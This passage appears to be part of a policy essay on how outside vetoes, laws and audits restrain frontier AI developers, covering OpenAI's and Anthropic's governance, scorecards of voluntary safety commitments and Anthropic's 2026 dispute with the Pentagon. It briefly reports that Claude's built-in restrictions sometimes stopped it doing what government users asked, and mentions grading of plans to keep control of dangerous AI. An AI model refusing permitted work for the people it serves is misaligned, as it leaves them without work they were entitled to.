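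The law Dario Amodei proposed in November 2026 would give the American government this power, but it remains a proposal. The European Union's AI Act grants part of this power by letting the European Commission require developers to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and fine those that refuse. The Act set August 2026 as the start of these enforcement powers. They apply only to the European market, so a developer could still train the model and sell it elsewhere.

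Developers had earlier responded to a similar American bill when it seemed likely to pass. In 2024 California's legislature approved SB 1047, which would have forbidden the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. OpenAI opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes that would narrow the state's power to act before any harm had occurred, and after amendments it judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The governor vetoed the bill. Anthropic now asks for a stronger power than the one it wanted to narrow. Its view of the danger may have changed, or a federal law that binds every developer may suit it better than a Californian one.

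A legal power to block training would also need officials willing to use it. Lenin feared that the republics' right to secede would be "a mere scrap of paper" in the hands of the old officials. A regulator that admires the industry or depends on it for weapons could likewise let this power go unused.

### A profitable but risky release

Imagine that a developer has finished a model that would bring in $2 billion, and its managers want to launch in two weeks. There is a 2% chance that criminals would use the model to cause $200 billion of damage, so the expected harm to the public is $4 billion. The company could pay at most $20 billion in compensation, which makes its own expected loss $400 million. It therefore expects to gain $1.6 billion from a release that would leave society worse off.

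If the developer is OpenAI, the managers would report the test results to the company's board, and the chair of the Safety and Security Committee would see the same papers. The committee could order a halt even if the model had passed every internal threshold. The managers could first try to persuade the nonprofit's directors, many of whom may also be directors of the company. The directors could reduce the committee's authority after warning the attorney general, who could sue if he thought this broke the agreement. If the directors supported the committee, the managers could still ask the staff to threaten to leave, which worked in 2023. The most likely failure is that the results never reach the company's board, which would leave the committee with no reason to act.

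At Anthropic, the trustees could not order a halt. An objection would naturally go to the board's safety and risk committee, and on the board the four directors elected by the Trust could outvote the other three. If a seat were vacant and the board split evenly, the chief executive could decide. If the Trust's directors approved the release, the trustees could replace them with people who would withdraw the model, but probably not within two weeks. Customers and the criminals would then lose access, though the criminals might already have done the damage. If the trustees did get the release stopped, the founders and employees could overrule the Trust.

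The table shows how three vetoes from outside the company would affect the same release. The first two are hypothetical, and the third assumes that Congress has passed a law like the one Amodei proposes.

| Outside veto | Where it would stop the release | How someone could undo the stop |
|---|---|---|
| Required approval by an evaluator | Before launch, when the evaluator refuses to sign | The developer finds a more lenient evaluator or ends the arrangement |
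| Contract with a $3 billion penalty | In the managers' own calculations, since they would now lose $1.4 billion by launching | The other party waives the penalty, or the gain from launching grows |
| Law letting a government block training or release | Before training, if officials foresee the danger, or before launch | A court overrules the officials, a new government reverses them, or Congress repeals the law |

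The contract is the most sensitive to competition. If a rival is about to launch a similar model and being first would bring in $4 billion rather than $2 billion, the developer gains $600 million even after paying the penalty. The evaluator's refusal would not depend on the amount at stake, although the developer would have more reason to look for a way around it.

If the developer planned to publish the weights, only a veto before publication would help.

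### Who restrains the veto holders

People who are meant to restrain a company may come to share its interests. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the trustee Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge of California's Supreme Court, left the Trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that he favoured the company as a trustee. But other trustees now know that a senior job there is possible, and outsiders will wonder whether the next trustee to approve something doubtful is hoping for a job offer. A rule barring trustees from working for Anthropic for several years after leaving would be a small burden and remove that suspicion.

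Veto holders may also be independent but lack expertise. In October 2026 the trustees were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and an astrophysicist. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not for AI safety. That description is fair, but trustees don't need to know how to train a model if they can hire people who do. Giving them their own budget and technical staff would help more than replacing an economist with an engineer who had to rely on Anthropic's presentations.

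A more serious worry is that veto holders may misuse their power. Fortune compares OpenAI's old structure with that of Ben & Jerry's, which kept an independent board after Unilever bought it. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's said it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory, and several American states withdrew almost $1 billion of pension money from Unilever. Fried, a critic of the arrangement, told Fortune that the board's members "couldn't easily be removed", however much damage they did.

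The protection that makes veto holders independent of a company also makes them hard to correct, and even a competent veto holder will often be wrong. Suppose 5 in every 100 releases are dangerous, and the holder stops 80% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the safe ones. It will stop 4 dangerous releases and 9 or 10 safe ones, so about 70% of its refusals will be mistakes. If each mistake costs $100 million in delay and each dangerous release would cause $4 billion of expected harm, the veto is still worth having by a wide margin, although the company will be able to cite many delays that really were needless.

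Limiting the veto protects a company from a hostile or foolish holder better than making the holder easy to dismiss. The veto could cover only catastrophic risks, require written reasons, and lapse after 90 days unless a second body confirmed it. The holder could then delay the company but not run it. If the company could dismiss the holder at will, the veto would not constrain it.

Directors of an ordinary company may be unable to obey such a veto lawfully, because they owe duties to investors. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that Twitter's directors would have breached their duty if they had refused Elon Musk's very high offer because they thought him the wrong person to own the platform. Public benefit corporations exist to give directors more freedom, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have chosen this form. OpenAI's directors must consider only the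 mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide questions of safety and security.

The greater difficulty with a public benefit corporation is that the law permits directors to sacrifice profit but rarely makes them do it. Members of the public cannot sue directors who neglect the public benefit. Shareholders can, and for a listed company the combined stake Delaware requires is never more than $2 million, so a worried philanthropist could buy enough stock to sue Anthropic. But if directors are informed and have no personal stake, Delaware's courts will accept how they balance profit against the public benefit unless no sensible person would have approved the decision. A suit would probably fail against directors who read a model's safety report and released the model anyway, though it might expose directors who never read the report.

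## Whether developers keep their promises, and who believes them

Most promises AI developers make give outsiders no veto and carry no penalty if broken, so outsiders can only check afterwards whether the companies kept them. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on safety, security and public trust. Nine more companies had signed by July 2024. The White House created no means of monitoring the commitments.

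### The White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked all 16 companies. They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company offers rewards to outsiders who find flaws in its AI systems, and answered them from what each company itself had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored every company and agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

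The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple, the last to sign, scored 13%. The table shows the average for each commitment.

| Commitment | Average score | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Label AI-made sound and images | 92% | Half the companies made no such models and passed automatically |
| Report publicly on models | 64% | All 16 described what their models can do, but only 5 published safety evaluations |
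| Study risks to society | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their safety teams |
| Share information on risks | 53% | All 16 had joined a forum, but only OpenAI and Anthropic shared private information with the government |
| Test models by attacking them | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every risk on the list |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company met the item on helping citizens understand AI |
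| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Half the companies scored zero |
| Protect unreleased model weights | 17% or 23% | At least 10 companies scored zero |

The last row has two figures because the paper's introduction lists Palantir among the companies that scored zero for protecting weights, while its detailed results give Palantir full marks. The commitment to protect weights ranks last with either figure.

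Ease of checking seems to explain the top and bottom of the table, since anyone can examine an image for a label but outsiders cannot see how a company guards its weights. It explains the middle less well. A reward scheme for outsiders is useless unless they know about it, yet half the companies had no public evidence of one. A reader can find a safety evaluation as easily as a description of a model's abilities, but about three times as many companies published the description. Wang and colleagues point out that companies have a market incentive to report capabilities, because doing so helps sell the model. Companies most reliably kept the promises that suited their business, and outsiders can learn the least about a company's intentions from those.

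Vague wording also made some promises easy to keep. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

A score of zero means that a company published no adequate evidence, which is different from breaking a promise. A company might guard its weights well and say nothing, since describing its defences in detail could help a thief. But for each question about protecting weights, at least one company answered publicly, so the others could probably have disclosed more. The scores also don't show how much the promises changed companies' conduct. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69% and those that signed that September averaged 45%, perhaps because companies that already worked this way were more willing to sign.

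### The Seoul commitments and the AI Safety Index

Sixteen companies, including some of the same ones, made a more specific promise at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The law firm Freshfields explains that each agreed to publish a safety framework before a summit in France in early 2025. The framework would set thresholds beyond which the company would consider a risk intolerable, and the company would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below them.

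The first part had a deadline, and anyone could check online whether a company had met it. Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* describes the grades that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, gave the 16 companies. None received more than a B-, and six received an F. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, later counted twelve companies with published policies. Two of the twelve, Magic and Nvidia, were not original signatories, so six of the 16 still had no policy on METR's list. The promise was easy to check but not binding, because a company that missed the deadline faced only embarrassment.

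The promise to hold back a dangerous model is much harder to check. The company chooses the threshold, measures the risk and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. It can also rewrite the policy, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers safety practices more broadly. The institute, which campaigned for a pause in AI development in 2023, asked seven experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators. The experts used evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and the companies' survey answers. The table shows the overall grades and the grades in three of the six areas, from the institute's summary.

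| Company | Overall | Information sharing | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | B- | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | B- | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | D- | D | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F |
| Mistral | F | D- | F | F |

"Existential safety" covers a company's plans for keeping control of AI that could threaten humanity. The leading companies got their lowest grades in this category and their highest for sharing information. This resembles the pattern in the White House audit, but the low grades are partly because nobody yet knows how to control such systems.

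The grades are expert opinions rather than a count of promises kept, and the institute publishes only the averages. Some of the findings are factual, however. Two years after signing in Seoul, Zhipu still had not published a safety framework, and the panel was still urging Mistral, another signatory, to publish a full one.

### Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

Audits seldom take place just when keeping a promise begins to hurt a company. In February 2026 the American government put Anthropic in that position over one of its promises.

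American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the military always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons can kill without a human decision. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Defense Department told Anthropic in autumn 2025 that it must remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

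On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the head of the department, met Amodei. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant to keep saboteurs out of military systems, and cut it off from the department and its partners. Or he might deem Anthropic essential to national security and force it to supply Claude without restrictions.

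O'Brien (2026) reported for the Associated Press that Amodei replied two days later that the company "cannot in good conscience accede". On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the label and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

The refusal put at risk an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic told the court that the full penalties could cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related customers, and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with doubts about working with it, and one large partner switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic had good reason to give the court a high estimate,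 and Judge Rita Lin suspended many of the penalties in March, before their full effects were known.

The department had applied the label under two laws, which led to two lawsuits. In August Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim in the case before her. She found that the government had punished the company for publicly criticising the government and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. The department feared that Anthropic might sabotage Claude during a war, but the evidence showed that the company could not see, alter or shut down a model once the department had installed it. She noted that on 4 March, the day after the formal decision, the official who had written the case for the label told Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement.

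In September, a federal appeals court in Washington decided the other case for the department by two votes to one. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the majority found "ample support" for the department's view of the risk. The restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The majority thought the department had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because Anthropic supported regulation. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, wrote in late November that the court would probably agree to do so.

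The two sides still describe the dispute differently. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* says that today's models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. It adds that, as far as the company knows, its two exceptions had never affected a government mission. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations.

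Part of the accusation rested on an offer that Anthropic apparently meant as flexibility. According to the official who wrote the case for the label, the company said in December that officials could call it in real time to request an exception to one of its limits. The department took this to mean that a supplier wanted to approve military operations.

### What the refusal shows

Anthropic's refusal is good evidence that it cared about the two limits. It refused knowing what Hegseth had threatened, and a developer interested only in revenue would have had a strong reason to accept. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break. In a memo to staff, Amodei dismissed the safeguards that OpenAI had reportedly negotiated as "safety theater", though as the head of a rival company he was not a neutral judge.

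The refusal may also have helped Anthropic keep employees who had joined because of its principles, and its public stand against the Pentagon brought it enormous publicity. These benefits make the sacrifice somewhat smaller, but in February the company could not have counted on them to outweigh the losses Hegseth was threatening.

The refusal is less clear evidence of whether Anthropic will keep its other promises. In the same month, the company withdrew its promise to pause training. One difference is that a pause would have let competitors overtake it in its main business, whereas losing military customers did not stop it from building better models. Anthropic's willingness to give up a contract is therefore little evidence of whether it would give up its lead. The case also does not show what the company would do if it became so powerful that no government could punish it.

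The promise was a weak limit on what the military could do from the start. The restrictions existed only in a contract, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the department used Claude. Once Anthropic refused the new terms, the department could turn to other suppliers. Those suppliers are not necessarily less trustworthy, since an honest developer might agree with the Pentagon's argument that elected leaders and the law should decide how the military uses AI.

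### How different audiences responded

Government lawyers told Lin that the department could not "trust" Anthropic to ensure the integrity of its models. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that two of the appeals judges suggested at a hearing in May that this lack of trust could help justify the label. Anthropic's willingness to keep its limits could reassure people who feared surveillance, but it gave the military a reason to doubt that the company would follow orders.

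Other officials were more welcoming. In April, senior White House staff held what Anthropic called productive talks with Amodei about the company's Mythos model, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun to use it. But officials had reason to want the model's hacking abilities whether or not they trusted Anthropic.

According to the journalist Booth, Claude overtook ChatGPT to become the most popular free app on Apple's American chart on 28 February, the day after the government's announcement. Some people probably downloaded it to show approval, but others may have done so because it was in the news. A free download is also a weak measure of trust, since it commits the user to nothing. Many business customers, who had more to lose, were alarmed.

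The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief that OpenAI and Google employees filed in support of Anthropic in March, in their personal capacities. This took some courage for the OpenAI employees, whose company had made a deal with the Pentagon two weeks earlier. Retired senior officers and 149 former judges also filed briefs supporting Anthropic. But people can oppose a company's punishment without trusting the company. Thirty-eight people who work on AI told Lin's court that the penalties could silence professional debate, an argument that would apply equally to a company they disliked.

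The Future of Life Institute's expert panel gave Anthropic an overall grade of C+ both before the refusal, in winter 2025, and after it, in summer 2026. The panel criticised Anthropic's "questionable military engagements" despite the company's two limits, citing a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, and recommended stronger safeguards for military use. The comparison is rough because the grade covers so many subjects that opinion about this one could have changed without affecting it. Anthropic also weakened its promise to pause between the two grades, so the effects of the two decisions on its grade may have offset each other. The panel urged Anthropic to reverse the change to that promise.

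### What opinion polls measure

Many Americans distrusted AI companies before these events. The Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that 59% of 5,410 adults surveyed in August 2024 had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. So did 55% of about 1,000 AI experts, which suggests that ignorance of the technology does not explain the distrust.

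In May 2025, 31% of Americans surveyed by Gallup and Bentley University said they trusted businesses "some" or "a lot" to use AI responsibly, up from 21% in 2023. "Businesses" includes banks and shops that use AI as well as the companies that develop it, so the increase may have little to do with frontier developers.

Neither question named a developer or anything a developer had given up, and someone could distrust the industry but still trust one company in it. Both polls came before 2026, so they cannot show how people reacted to Anthropic's refusal or its later training delay. Even a poll taken afterwards could not separate the effect of either decision from the effect of other news.

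Researchers could measure the effect of a single concession by telling a random half of survey respondents about it and then asking everyone how much they trust the company. The researchers would need to report separately on people who already distrusted the company, since that group may be affected least, as in the experiments on the Iran nuclear agreement.
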